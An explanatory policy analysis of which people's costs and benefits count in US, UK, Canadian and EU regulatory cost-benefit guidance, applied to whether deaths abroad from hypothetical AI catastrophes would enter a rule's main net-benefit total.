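# Whose costs and benefits count in national regulatory analysis, and whether AI catastrophe harms abroad are included

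## What standing means and which documents set it

Governments in most rich countries estimate the effects of a new regulation before they adopt it. The official document containing the estimate is called a regulatory analysis, or an impact assessment in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Its main tool is cost-benefit analysis. Officials list what the rule would change, put a money value on as many of those changes as they can, and subtract the costs from the benefits to get the rule's net benefit. A positive net benefit means that, among the people the officials counted, the winners gain more than the losers lose.

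A regulatory analysis compares a forecast of the world with the rule to a forecast of the world without it, called the baseline. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees this work, defined the baseline in its *Circular No. A-4* (2023) as an "analytically reasonable forecast" of what would happen if the agency did nothing. That guidance is no longer in force. Analysts count deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money an agency assigns to preventing one expected death. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy on Cost-Benefit Analysis* defines this value by what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $80 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death, without putting a price on any particular person's life.

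Standing is the status of a person or body whose gains and losses a cost-benefit analysis counts. Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae introduced the term to the field in 1986. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, compares it with standing in law, which a person needs before a court will hear a suit. Zerbe points out that in practice somebody has to decide whether foreigners or criminal activity count, even under the old formula that the analyst adds up impacts "to whomsoever they accrue".

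*Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into where, who and what. "Where" sets the jurisdiction, which may be a nation, a part of one or something larger. "Who" concerns which people inside it count, with undocumented residents as an example of a hard case. "What" concerns which of those people's preferences the analyst should respect, including preferences for public goods that express "moral sentiments". Deaths abroad raise both a "where" question and a "what" question, because a resident may care enough about strangers in another country to pay to keep them alive, and the analyst then has to decide whether that willingness to pay is a domestic benefit. Boardman and colleagues also observe that most government agencies give only permissive or vague guidance on these questions.

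### A rule that passes or fails on who counts

The choice of whose costs and benefits to count can turn a net benefit into a net cost. OMB mentions the charges that US rules can place on visitors before they arrive, such as fees for medical exams. In an invented example, a rule requires two million foreign tourists a year to take an exam that costs each of them $50. The exams spare US residents $60 million of illness a year, and the government spends $10 million a year running the scheme. An analyst who counts only US residents finds a net benefit of $50 million a year. An analyst who also counts the tourists subtracts their $100 million in exam costs and finds a net cost of $50 million a year.

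An analyst could also give the tourists partial weight. The foreign weight *w*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a domestic loss's value that an analysis gives to the same loss suffered by a foreigner abroad. The net benefit in the example is then 50 − 100*w* million dollars, so the rule breaks even when *w* is 0.5.

Standing here depends on a person's citizenship and residence, not on where they happen to be. A foreign effect is a gain or loss to people who are neither citizens nor residents of the regulating country. If a tourist who lives abroad and is not a US citizen loses an hour in a queue at a US airport, that loss is a foreign effect. A Mexican citizen who lives in Texas is a resident, since OMB uses "residents" for all non-citizens who live in the United States.

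A regulatory analysis can include both a primary analysis and a supplementary one. The primary analysis produces the total that the agency reports as the rule's net benefit. A supplementary analysis is a separate calculation shown beside it but left out of that total. Both terms come from the 2023 edition of the US Circular, but they fit the other countries' documents well enough. In the tourist case, the agency might report plus $50 million as its primary result and minus $50 million in a supplementary table, or the reverse.

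Analysts cannot put a monetary value on some effects. OMB directs them to report these in physical units, such as lives saved, or to describe them in words where that is impossible. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for this kind of work, also allows for costs and benefits that officials cannot express in pounds. So deaths abroad from an AI catastrophe could appear in the main total, on a separate line, only in words, or nowhere.

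Effects described in the text but left out of the total can still influence a minister or an agency head. The UK government does not choose projects by their benefit-cost ratio alone, and Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, lets US agencies weigh effects they cannot quantify when they judge whether a rule's benefits justify its costs. But a written description is easier to overlook than a number, and nobody can compare it directly with a compliance cost of $400 million.

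### The four sets of guidance

In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to analyse their significant rules, with the most demanding requirements for "economically significant" ones. *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews draft rules, defines these mainly as rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. A rule with a smaller effect can also qualify if it would materially harm, for example, a sector of the economy, the environment or public safety.

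OMB's instructions for doing the analysis are in Circular A-4, first issued in 2003. OMB published a draft replacement in April 2023, received 4,492 comments on it according to *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025), and issued the final version that November. About fourteen months later, on January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) directs OMB to revoke the 2023 edition and reinstate the 2003 one. But OMB had also made similar revisions in 2023 to Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, and those were still in effect when Robinson wrote.

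The other three jurisdictions have had no such reversal. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, is responsible for the Green Book, whose current text dates from February 2026. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat, a central body that supervises departments, publishes a short mandatory policy and a longer Cost-Benefit Analysis Guide that explains the methods. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has Better Regulation Guidelines from 2021 and a toolbox of methods from 2023.

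| Guidance | Issuing body | Edition | What it applies to | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 (US) | OMB | 2003, reinstated in 2025 | Federal rules that need an analysis under Executive Order 12866 | The order makes the analysis compulsory; the Circular is guidance on how to do it |
| Green Book (UK) | HM Treasury | 2026 | Public spending proposals, and the appraisal of regulations | Mandatory for significant spending; departments "should" use it for regulations |
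| Cost-Benefit Analysis Guide (Canada) | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Current guide, under the policy of 2018 | All proposed federal regulations under the Cabinet Directive on Regulation | Yes: the policy makes departments responsible for adhering to it |
| Better Regulation Guidelines (EU) | European Commission | Guidelines of 2021, toolbox of 2023 | The Commission's own initiatives with significant expected effects | Internal instructions to Commission staff, without the force of law |

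Canada has the strictest rules on paper. Every regulatory proposal needs a cost-benefit analysis, and its depth depends on the proposal's expected cost. If that cost is below $1 million a year, a department may describe costs and benefits in words. At $1 million or more, it must express both in dollars or, if it cannot, get the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to agree to a "rigorous qualitative analysis" instead. A serious safety rule for AI developers would very probably reach that threshold, so a Canadian department would have to try to put a dollar value on the catastrophe it hoped to prevent, unless the Secretariat agreed to a qualitative analysis.

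The British position is looser for regulation than for spending, which matters because an AI safety rule would mostly impose costs on companies and need little public money. Departments should use the Green Book's method for such a rule, while a separate document, the Better Regulation Framework, governs scrutiny and clearance in England.

In comments to OMB in June 2023, Robinson, who has worked on regulatory analyses for over forty years, wrote that U.S. agencies often ignore several of the Circular's requirements. She said many analyses of major rules lacked reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and some had no quantitative estimate of benefits. She could not tell whether the cause was missing data, lack of time, disagreement with the requirements, weak enforcement or a wish not to undermine the administration's preferred policy. Her complaint concerned the 2003 edition,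 which is now back in force. Analysts may therefore not estimate foreign deaths even when a provision allows them to be counted.

### Five kinds of effect

A transboundary AI catastrophe harm is mass death or comparable loss in one country caused by an AI system developed, deployed or misused in another. Take an imaginary case. A company in California trains a powerful model, and a criminal group in a large Asian port city uses it to shut down the city's power and water for weeks. Tens of thousands of people die. A US agency is considering a rule on model security that would have made the attack much less likely, and its analysts have to decide what goes into the sum. The effects in front of them fall into five groups, which guidance may treat differently:

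- harm to residents at home;
- harm to citizens who live abroad;
- harm to foreigners that causes losses at home;
- harm to foreigners that causes no loss at home;
- costs and lost benefits of the rule itself for foreign firms and users.

If the attack spreads to American networks and people die in Ohio, their deaths count because they are harm to residents at home. The standing of American engineers and retirees who live in the port city is a little less clear. They are citizens but not residents, so they count under a citizenship test but not under a strict residence test.

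The loss to American importers whose supplier has stopped shipping is an indirect domestic effect, meaning a loss or gain at home that follows from something that happens to people abroad. OMB distinguishes effects that come through markets, as when foreign producers' costs reach US consumers or investors, from effects that come by other means, as when damage to an ecosystem abroad affects people in the United States. In both cases the analyst counts the loss at home, which here includes the importers' extra costs but not the dockworkers' deaths. Two disasters abroad with the same death toll can therefore have very different weights in a US analysis, depending on how much the United States trades with each place.

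The other deaths in the city cause no loss at home. In a poor country with few commercial ties to the regulating one, that could be nearly all of them. An economist might object that some of these deaths do cause a loss at home, because some residents there would pay to prevent them. This holds only if the analyst accepts such moral sentiments as benefits and can measure them.

Unlike the rest, the costs and lost benefits for foreign firms and users come from the rule itself and would arise even if no catastrophe happened. A developer in Paris that sells to American customers may have to pay for the same security measures, and a hospital in Nairobi may wait longer for a useful model. These effects are hard to sort by nationality because a firm's gains and losses end up, as OMB notes, with its customers, owners and workers, who may be a mix of Americans and foreigners. The Paris developer,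 for example, may have American pension funds among its shareholders. These costs count against the rule, while the foreign lives it saves count in its favour, so an analyst who includes only one of the two biases the result.

Standing depends on who suffers the harm, not on where the AI system came from. If a model built in another country kills residents of the regulating country, those deaths count under all four sets of guidance. But an analysis credits a rule only with the difference it makes compared with having no such rule. A Canadian rule that binds only Canadian developers might do little about a model trained elsewhere, so its analysis might show a small benefit even though Canadian lives count.

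The reverse case, in which a country hosts the leading developers, is more troubling. That country has the best chance of preventing deaths abroad because its rules reach the companies directly. But its own analysts treat those deaths as foreign effects, so on paper its government may have the least reason to prevent them.

The same categories apply to harms far smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into an Australian health insurance portal and exposes patients' records. In a US analysis of a rule against such incidents, any loss to an Australian patient would be a foreign effect, while an Australian agency would count the same loss as harm to a domestic resident. The US analysis would treat an American patient living in Sydney as a citizen abroad. If Australian hospitals responded by no longer buying the American company's products, its lost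 sales would be an indirect domestic effect in the US analysis, and could be counted even if the patients' losses were not.

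## The US rule of 2003, restored in 2025

Two sentences on page 15 of Circular A-4 (2003) now determine whose gains and losses count in a US regulatory analysis. The first, the "people sentence", tells agencies to "focus on benefits and costs that accrue to" American "citizens and residents". The second, the "borders sentence", applies where agencies "choose to evaluate a regulation that is likely to have effects" beyond the country's borders, and says "these effects should be reported separately."

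In the memo sending Circular A-4 to agencies, *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, OMB director Bolten (2003) described the circular as guidance on the analyses that Executive Order 12866 already required. The circular refined a "best practices" document that OMB had written in 1996. According to Graham (2004), in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, agencies had to follow it for economically significant proposed rules from January 1, 2004, and for final rules a year later.

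### Reading the two sentences

"Focus" is looser than "include only". An analyst can focus on Americans and still cover effects on people abroad, including by putting a dollar figure on deaths there. That figure stays out of the main total because the sentence on effects beyond US borders ends with an instruction to report them separately.

A gain or loss "accrues" to the people it ends up affecting, wherever it began. If a factory fire in Vietnam raises the price of shoes in Ohio, the added cost accrues to the Ohio shopper. "Citizens and residents" covers anyone who is either a citizen or a resident.

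The words "where you choose" can be read in two ways. Read literally, they let the analyst choose whether to evaluate "a regulation", but agencies must evaluate any economically significant one, so they would have to report foreign effects whenever such a rule was likely to have them. The more common reading is that the analyst chooses whether to evaluate the foreign effects. The interagency group that set the government's estimate of damage from carbon emissions in 2010 took it this way, and wrote that analysis from the domestic perspective was required and from the international perspective optional. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, a comparison of the 2003 text with the draft of its replacement, paraphrased the sentence without its opening words, which makes reporting foreign effects sound like a duty. The optional reading is probably right, because otherwise the word "choose" would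 be redundant. On that reading, an agency can leave deaths abroad out of its analysis completely without departing from the Circular.

If an agency does decide to report foreign effects, it can choose how to report them "separately." It could print a table of foreign deaths, with dollar values, directly under the main total, or write one paragraph in an appendix. The two sentences also don't set a weight for foreign effects. An agency could value a death in Manila at the full American value of a statistical life or at some fraction of it, and the main total would be the same either way.

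### A sentence about people and a sentence about borders

In its explanation of the 2023 edition, OMB (2023) called the old wording "potentially unclear". One sentence in the old wording sorts effects by who bears them, and another sorts them by where they happen. OMB pointed out that these groupings differ. Some Americans are outside the country at any moment, and events abroad can cost Americans money whether or not they live there.

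If an American engineer living in the Asian port city died in the attack, the people sentence would put her death in the main total because she was a citizen, while the borders sentence would put it on a separate line because she died abroad. The better reading gives priority to the people sentence, since it mentions citizens as well as residents, and the extra word would add very little if citizens abroad didn't count. An agency could also include her in the total and show deaths of Americans abroad as a sub-line, as long as it doesn't count her twice. The choice has little effect on the size of the total. If 200 of the 40,000 dead were Americans, it would move half of one percent of the deaths.

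Suppose the attack spreads to the United States and a German tourist dies in an Ohio hospital that has lost power. The analysis focuses on citizens and residents, and he is neither. The instruction to report effects beyond the borders separately doesn't cover him either, because he died inside them. Taken literally, the two sentences leave his death out. An agency would probably count it anyway, because analysts usually estimate deaths from the number of people exposed to a hazard in an area, and few would try to subtract the tourists.

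When a disaster abroad damages the American economy, some of the losses are easier to classify. The American importers' losses fall on residents at home and go in the main total, while the dockworkers' deaths go on a separate line if the agency reports them. Damage to the port itself is harder to classify if an American pension fund owns part of it. The wrecked cranes are in Asia, but some of the loss falls on a retired teacher in Oregon. Her loss belongs in the main total if the agency classifies losses by person, but outside it if the agency classifies them by territory. The sentence about people again gives the more sensible answer, because her pension loses the same amount wherever the cranes stood.

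An analyst who accepts that answer still has to trace the losses. For one port, the analyst can check shipping contracts and share registers. If a catastrophe disrupts several countries at once, nobody could trace every loss to an American household, and the 2003 text contains no instruction to try. The 2023 edition included guidance that such indirect effects might be important to estimate. Without that guidance, an agency short of time may count only the deaths in the United States.

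### Uneven counting under the old text

Agencies applied the two sentences unevenly. OMB found that they had long counted some gains and losses to foreigners abroad and left out others, often without adequately explaining why. As evidence, it cited a 2008 review it had carried out with the European Commission's Secretariat-General on how American and European impact assessments treat effects on international trade and investment.

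An analysis can include foreign costs but omit foreign benefits without anybody deciding that it should. To estimate the cost of a new standard for cars, an analyst may multiply the extra cost per car by the number of cars sold in the United States, including imports. Foreign manufacturers absorb part of that cost, so the main total includes losses to shareholders in Japan or Germany. If the same manufacturers then build safer cars for their home markets too, the lives saved there are a foreign benefit, but the analyst will probably never look for it.

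Counting foreign costs and foreign benefits differently can change whether a rule shows a net benefit or a net cost. A hypothetical security rule for AI developers costs $300 million a year, of which $120 million falls on foreign owners and customers. It prevents expected losses of $250 million a year to Americans and $500 million a year to people abroad.

| What the analyst counts | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
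|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $250 million | $180 million | $70 million |
| Everyone | $750 million | $300 million | $450 million |
| All costs, American benefits only | $250 million | $300 million | −$50 million |
| All benefits, American costs only | $750 million | $180 million | $570 million |

The rule passes whether the analyst counts only Americans or everyone, though by a wider margin if everyone is counted. It fails only if the analyst counts foreigners' costs but not their benefits. This is the mistake to watch for with an AI rule, because a developer's compliance costs are fairly easy to estimate and the deaths the rule might prevent in other countries are not.

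In climate rules, by contrast, agencies put foreign benefits in the main total while the 2003 text was in force. ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric* (2025), a law firm's note, traces the history of the social cost of carbon, the money value of the long-term damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration began using it in 2009 and decided to count damage worldwide because carbon dioxide affects the whole planet. Critics complained that agencies were setting worldwide benefits against national costs. The first Trump administration stopped the practice and the Biden administration revived it, though the two sentences on page 15 stayed the same for most of that time.

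### How the 2003 text came back

The 2003 text was restored in two steps, so sources date its return to either January or February 2025. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on January 31 and the Federal Register printed on February 6, directed OMB to make the change. OMB did so on February 12, in memo M-25-15, according to the White House list of OMB memoranda. February 12 is the better date for the change.

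The order reinstated the version "issued on September 17, 2003" without changes, so the two sentences on scope returned with the same ambiguity that OMB had described fifteen months earlier. The order also revoked the 2023 edition along with "all accompanying appendices, guidelines, and documents", which seems to include OMB's explanation of what was wrong with the 2003 wording. Analysts can still learn from the explanation, but they can't cite it as current guidance.

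On April 8, 2025, OMB also rescinded the 2023 revision of Circular A-94, its guidance on federal spending, which removed the mismatch between the two circulars that Robinson described. The White House list of memos, which runs to June 24, 2026, includes no later memo on Circular A-4. OMB announced the text by memo in 2003 and reinstated it by memo in 2025, so the lack of a new memo is fairly good evidence that OMB did not revise it in that period.

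### Greenhouse gases, where OMB went further than the Circular

OMB's memo M-25-27, issued on May 5, 2025, changed what agencies count in one field, greenhouse gas emissions, without changing the Circular. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, the memo told agencies that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a statute requires an analysis, agencies should do the minimum that satisfies it, consult the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about what that minimum is, and follow the 2003 Circular. If a lower court seems to require more, they should ask the Justice Department whether the government will decline to apply that court's reasoning in other cases.

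The memo is much narrower than the two sentences on scope. An agency that followed only those sentences would include climate damage to Americans in the main total and could report climate damage to foreigners on a separate line. Under the memo, agencies will usually leave both out of the dollar figures.

The 2003 Circular allows a separate report on effects abroad, so ArentFox Schiff overstates it by describing it as an instruction to consider domestic and not global effects. But many people read the Circular that way, and an agency lawyer who does will advise against reporting effects abroad, even separately.

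OMB also justified the change by citing uncertainty, arguing that figures for carbon damage can mislead because many factors affect the climate, world birth rates change and economists disagree about how to discount the future. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are less certain than estimates of climate damage, which rest on decades of measurements, so an official could use nearly the same argument to leave AI deaths out of an analysis.

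The memos OMB had listed by June 2026 contain no such instruction for AI rules. Its 2025 AI memos cover how the government itself uses and buys AI systems. An AI rule would therefore fall under the ordinary 2003 text, unless OMB decided to treat AI as it treated carbon.

### What the Circular can make an agency do

The Circular is guidance, and nobody can sue an agency merely for breaking it. Executive Order 12866, on which it is based, creates no rights that a private party can enforce, and the Federal Register text of the 2025 order contains a similar clause. In practice, OIRA enforces the Circular. Agencies must submit a draft of each significant rule for OIRA's review, and OIRA can return the draft for more work. President Trump extended this review to independent agencies in February 2025 (Graham and Noe 2026, *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*), so a Federal Trade Commission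 (FTC) rule for AI developers could now go through OIRA too.

If Congress has told an agency which factors to consider, the agency must follow them whatever its cost-benefit analysis shows. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) makes this point about a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, in which the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. The article argues that the EPA's duties did not change, because Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that the agency would set air standards without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. An AI statute could work the same way. If Congress told an agency to prevent mass-casualty attacks "anywhere", deaths abroad would matter legally even if the agency left them out of its main total.

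Courts still consider costs and benefits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly about the relevant factors. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". That case was about the Clean Air Act, so the statute and cost-benefit analysis are less separate than Mondaq suggests.

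Graham and Noe think that judges will ask for this kind of weighing more often. They rely partly on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court cited *Michigan* twice and told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They also list lower-court decisions, including one from 2026 in which a court in Texas threw out an FTC rule on merger filings, partly because the agency had not shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. Graham ran OIRA when it issued the 2003 Circular, and he and Noe warn readers that they may be biased. Their forecast goes further than the Supreme Court's holding in *Loper Bright*, but they list enough cases to worry an agency whose own analysis shows a net cost.

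None of those rulings settles whose costs and benefits a court should compare. Two climate cases decided while the 2003 Circular was in force come closer. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators objected that the department had compared global climate benefits with national costs. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the rule. It accepted the department's explanation that carbon from the United States affects the whole world, and noted that the companies had not identified any foreign costs that the department left out.

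In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal trial court in California cancelled the Interior Department's repeal of most of a rule on methane leaks from public land. The department had used an estimate of climate damage that covered only the United States. The judge found the estimate arbitrary, partly because it missed damage abroad that would in turn harm Americans.

One court let an agency count effects on people abroad and another faulted an agency for ignoring them, though the Circular had not changed. A third dispute, over the Biden administration's carbon figures, ended in 2023 without a ruling on the merits, because the Fifth Circuit found that the states suing had not shown the injury required to bring the case.

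An agency regulating AI shouldn't rely on these cases too heavily. The judges could consider years of published economics on worldwide climate damage, and no comparable body of work exists for deaths from an AI attack. A single trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts. An agency can fairly infer from *Zero Zone* that a court won't strike down a rule just because the agency reported benefits to foreigners, or even relied on them, if the statute leaves room for this and the agency explains why the problem crosses borders.

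### What an AI rule's main total could include today

Suppose a US agency analysed the model-security rule today and followed the 2003 text, with the people sentence deciding the doubtful cases. The five kinds of effect would go to these places:

| Effect | In the main total | On a separate line |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to residents at home | Yes | No need |
| Harm to citizens who live abroad | Yes, on the better reading | Possible, if the agency goes by borders |
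| Harm to foreigners that causes losses at home | The loss at home only | The foreigners' own losses, if the agency chooses |
| Harm to foreigners that causes no loss at home | No | If the agency chooses |
| Costs and lost benefits for foreign firms and users | Only the part that reaches Americans | The rest, if the agency chooses |

In the port city case, the main total would include any deaths in Ohio, the deaths of Americans living in the city, and the losses of American importers and pension funds. The analysis would report almost all of the tens of thousands of deaths on the separate line or omit them. If the attack never reached the United States and the city traded little with the country, the benefits in the main total could be close to zero, while the costs would include everything American developers spent on compliance.

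An agency could try to put the foreign deaths in the main total anyway, as the Obama administration did with carbon. It would argue that a model stolen in California can kill people anywhere, so the harm is global, like the harm from carbon. The argument has some force, but the carbon figures got into the main total because the White House wanted them there. The current White House has told agencies to stop using those figures almost everywhere. In the order that restored the 2003 text, the President said his aim was the best possible quality of life "for each citizen". OIRA, which would have to clear the AI rule, would probably tell the agency to move the foreign deaths out of the total.

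Reporting harms abroad on a separate line is a more realistic aim. Under the 2003 text, an agency needs no special permission to estimate deaths abroad and print them beside the main result, and the head of the agency can then consider them when deciding. But the agency would have to choose to do the extra work and defend the estimate to a reviewing office that did not request it.

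## The US rule of 2023 and its four conditions for counting people abroad

The 2023 edition of Circular A-4, which was in force for about a year, kept the primary analysis focused on Americans in most cases. In certain contexts, a US agency could instead include everyone a rule affected, so deaths abroad could count in the main total.

According to the White House's *Regulatory Matters* page, the edition applied from March 1, 2024, to proposed rules and a few kinds of fast-track final rule, and from January 1, 2025, to other final rules. OMB rescinded it on February 12, 2025, so it covered new proposals for less than a year and most final rules for six weeks. Viscusi (2025), a Vanderbilt University economist who was one of nine peer reviewers of the draft for OMB, gives its duration as "a little over 2 months" in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*.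 That is too short for proposals and too long for most final rules.

### Americans first, with exceptions

In its April 2023 draft, OMB wrote that the primary analysis should focus on US citizens and residents "in many circumstances", as Hay and Xie reported. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, the final version also included a broader requirement that agencies consider all relevant effects "regardless of whether they result from a regulation's domestic applicability" or from its impact on foreign entities. These could include effects on US strategic interests, effects abroad that reach Americans and, in some cases, effects on noncitizens living abroad.

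The draft listed four contexts in which an agency might put those noncitizens in its primary analysis. OMB repeated the list in its explanation of the final text and defended it against critics. An agency could count people abroad when:

- effects on them are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate in any other way;
- effects on them are a useful proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that the effects on particular Americans do not fully capture;
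- regulating on the basis of global effects supports international cooperation, by potentially inducing other countries "to follow suit or maintain existing efforts";
- international or domestic legal obligations "require or support" a global calculation.

OMB introduced the list with the words "for example", so it was open. An agency could have proposed another context, perhaps the fact that anyone can copy a stolen AI model across a border in minutes. The National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small firms, wanted a much shorter list. It argued that the law generally lets agencies count people abroad only in diplomacy, military affairs, intelligence and trade. OMB replied that it saw no strong evidence that only those activities provoke reciprocity or retaliation, and that there were other good reasons to count people abroad. OMB set no test for new contexts, so an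 agency proposing one would have needed OIRA's agreement.

In three of the four conditions, foreigners are counted because of an American interest. Harm to them is a sign of harm to Americans or to the national interest, or the United States should count it so that other governments will protect Americans in return. Only the condition on legal obligations could be met without any benefit to Americans. OMB did not ask agencies to count foreign lives for their own sake, but an agency that met one of the conditions could include the whole foreign loss in its total, even if the American interest behind it was much smaller.

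### Foreign deaths as a proxy for losses at home

OMB had long used this kind of proxy in trade, accepting a global estimate of a rule's costs because analysts often cannot isolate the part that Americans pay.

For an AI catastrophe, an agency would need evidence that American losses rise and fall with losses abroad. How good that evidence could be depends on the kind of catastrophe. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen and released it in a foreign city, the disease would probably reach the United States, and a worse outbreak abroad would usually mean a worse one at home. Analysts could estimate the relationship from past pandemics. In the port city case, most of the deaths occur in the city, from the loss of power and water. American importers' losses depend on how much cargo they had there, which shipping records measure better than a death toll could.

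Malicious software falls in between. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies worldwide, including the American drug maker Merck. That case is evidence that a cyberattack abroad can cause large losses in the United States, but analysts can't derive a ratio from one case. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on the scale of the port city attack, so an agency would have to estimate its ratio from pandemics or ordinary cyberattacks.

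The agency would also have to scale the proxy. If past pandemics suggested one American death for every 25 deaths elsewhere, an estimate of 50,000 deaths abroad would be evidence of 2,000 American deaths. The agency would have good grounds for including those 2,000 in its total, but the proxy argument doesn't justify adding the 50,000 deaths abroad. OMB's wording seems to have allowed agencies to add them anyway, because it referred to including the effects on noncitizens themselves in the primary analysis.

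### National interests such as security and diplomacy

An agency that relied on national interests would need to name the interest, show that deaths abroad damage it, and explain why its estimates of harm to particular Americans don't include that damage. This would be fairly easy if the port city were in an allied country and supplied an American naval base. If the city were in a poor country with no such ties, the agency would have to rely on the fact that the model came from California.

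Of the four contexts, this one fits AI best. A government that had lost 40,000 people to an American company's product might demand compensation, ban American AI services or withdraw from a security agreement. It would probably react more strongly the more people had died, so the death toll is a better proxy for diplomatic damage than for lost trade.

Harm to American diplomacy is hard to quantify. Economists can estimate what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, but an ally's trust has no market price. Intelligence agencies may have assessed how foreign governments would respond to an AI disaster, though a regulator could hardly publish a classified assessment to support its estimate. An agency could show that American diplomacy is at stake, but it would have little basis for claiming that the harm equals the full value of 40,000 lives.

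### Reciprocity and the US-China dialogue

Reciprocity means that other countries adopt or keep controls because this country has adopted them. The argument that reciprocity justifies counting global effects comes mostly from climate economics. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have AI developers. Controls on its own developers would cost either country $100 million a year and prevent expected annual losses of $60 million at home and $60 million in the other country.

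| What the two countries do | Net result for this country, per year |
|---|---|
| Both adopt controls | 60 + 60 − 100 = $20 million |
| Only this country adopts them | 60 − 100 = −$40 million |
| Only the other country adopts them | $60 million |
| Neither adopts them | 0 |

If each government counts only its own residents, it weighs a cost of $100 million against a benefit of $60 million and rejects the controls. If both count everyone, each weighs the same cost against $120 million in benefits and adopts the controls, and both countries end up $20 million better off. But each would do better by free-riding, leaving the other to pay for controls. If they face the decision only once, free-riding is the best choice for either country, whatever the other does. Cooperation becomes more plausible when they face the decision repeatedly and each can drop its controls if the other does. The economist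 James Stock told OMB that regulating global harms at the efficient level could bring "predictable tit-for-tat responses".

In a joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 29 business organizations asked OMB to withdraw the draft. They argued that "complex domino effects are rare" and that other countries might well free-ride. OMB declined to say whether reciprocity or free-riding was more common, and told agencies to assess which, if either, was likely in each case. For AI, the business groups have a point about free-riding, because a country with looser rules might attract developers as well as save money.

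The American Petroleum Institute accepted that an agency could sometimes predict a foreign response, such as a retaliatory tariff. In other cases, it said, linking a US rule to foreign reciprocity was "extremely speculative" and didn't belong in an analysis. OMB answered that agencies could appropriately consider reciprocity in a range of circumstances and had to examine the evidence case by case. This fairly leaves the burden of proof on the agency.

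Arthur Fraas, a former branch chief at OIRA, and his co-authors proposed a stricter test, under which agencies would "credit only reductions associated with binding agreements, not goals or pledges." OMB rejected this too. It said that an agreement's legal form was not the only guide to what a government would do, and that agencies should judge foreign policies by the same standards of evidence as US state policies. OMB was right about legal form, since governments break some treaties and keep some informal promises, but the stricter test would have been much easier for a reviewer to check.

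The talks the United States and China announced in September 2026 are the most obvious evidence an American agency could offer on AI. Axios reported that month, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

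The talks would not meet the Fraas test, because a channel and a schedule of meetings do not bind either country to control its developers. Under OMB's approach, an agency could cite the talks, but they would carry little weight. The agency would need evidence that China would adopt or keep a particular control because of the American rule, and that the control would make a catastrophe less likely. Good evidence would include a Chinese draft regulation that took effect only if the United States acted, or a record of the two countries tightening and loosening their AI controls together. The two countries could negotiate such a bargain through the dialogue. The incident channel suggests that both governments see AI accidents as a diplomatic matter, which supports the argument from national interests more than the one from reciprocity.

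An agency also has to separate reciprocity from what China would do anyway, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to stop a Chinese model from killing people in Shanghai. OMB advised agencies to include the likely path of other governments' policies in the baseline where relevant, so controls that China would have adopted regardless don't count as an effect of the American rule. If the chance of Chinese controls is 50 percent without the American rule and 60 percent with it, the agency can claim only the 10-point increase.

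### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A treaty or statute requiring an agency to count people everywhere would settle the matter, but none does so for AI. The closest rule in international law is a state's duty to prevent serious harm to other states from activities on its territory. The classic case is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which the United States brought against Canada and which ended in 1941. The tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms and forests in Washington State.

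In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the duty in draft articles on hazardous activities. Under the articles, states should take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimize the risk, and should assess the possible harm abroad before they authorize a hazardous activity. The definition of risk includes a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which seems to fit an AI catastrophe.

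But the articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A reactor leak clearly qualifies, but an AI model that criminals steal in California and use to shut down a foreign power grid may not, because the physical damage results indirectly, through software and other people's crimes. Most of the cases concern pollution and shared rivers, so lawyers have little precedent to apply to software. The duty also requires only reasonable care, which a state can meet by licensing dangerous models without putting a value on deaths abroad.

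The duty therefore doesn't require a global calculation. It might support one, and the draft used the words "require or support". An agency could argue that it can't tell what level of care is reasonable until it has estimated the harm abroad. This is a respectable argument, but the agency could make that judgment just as well with the estimate in a separate table.

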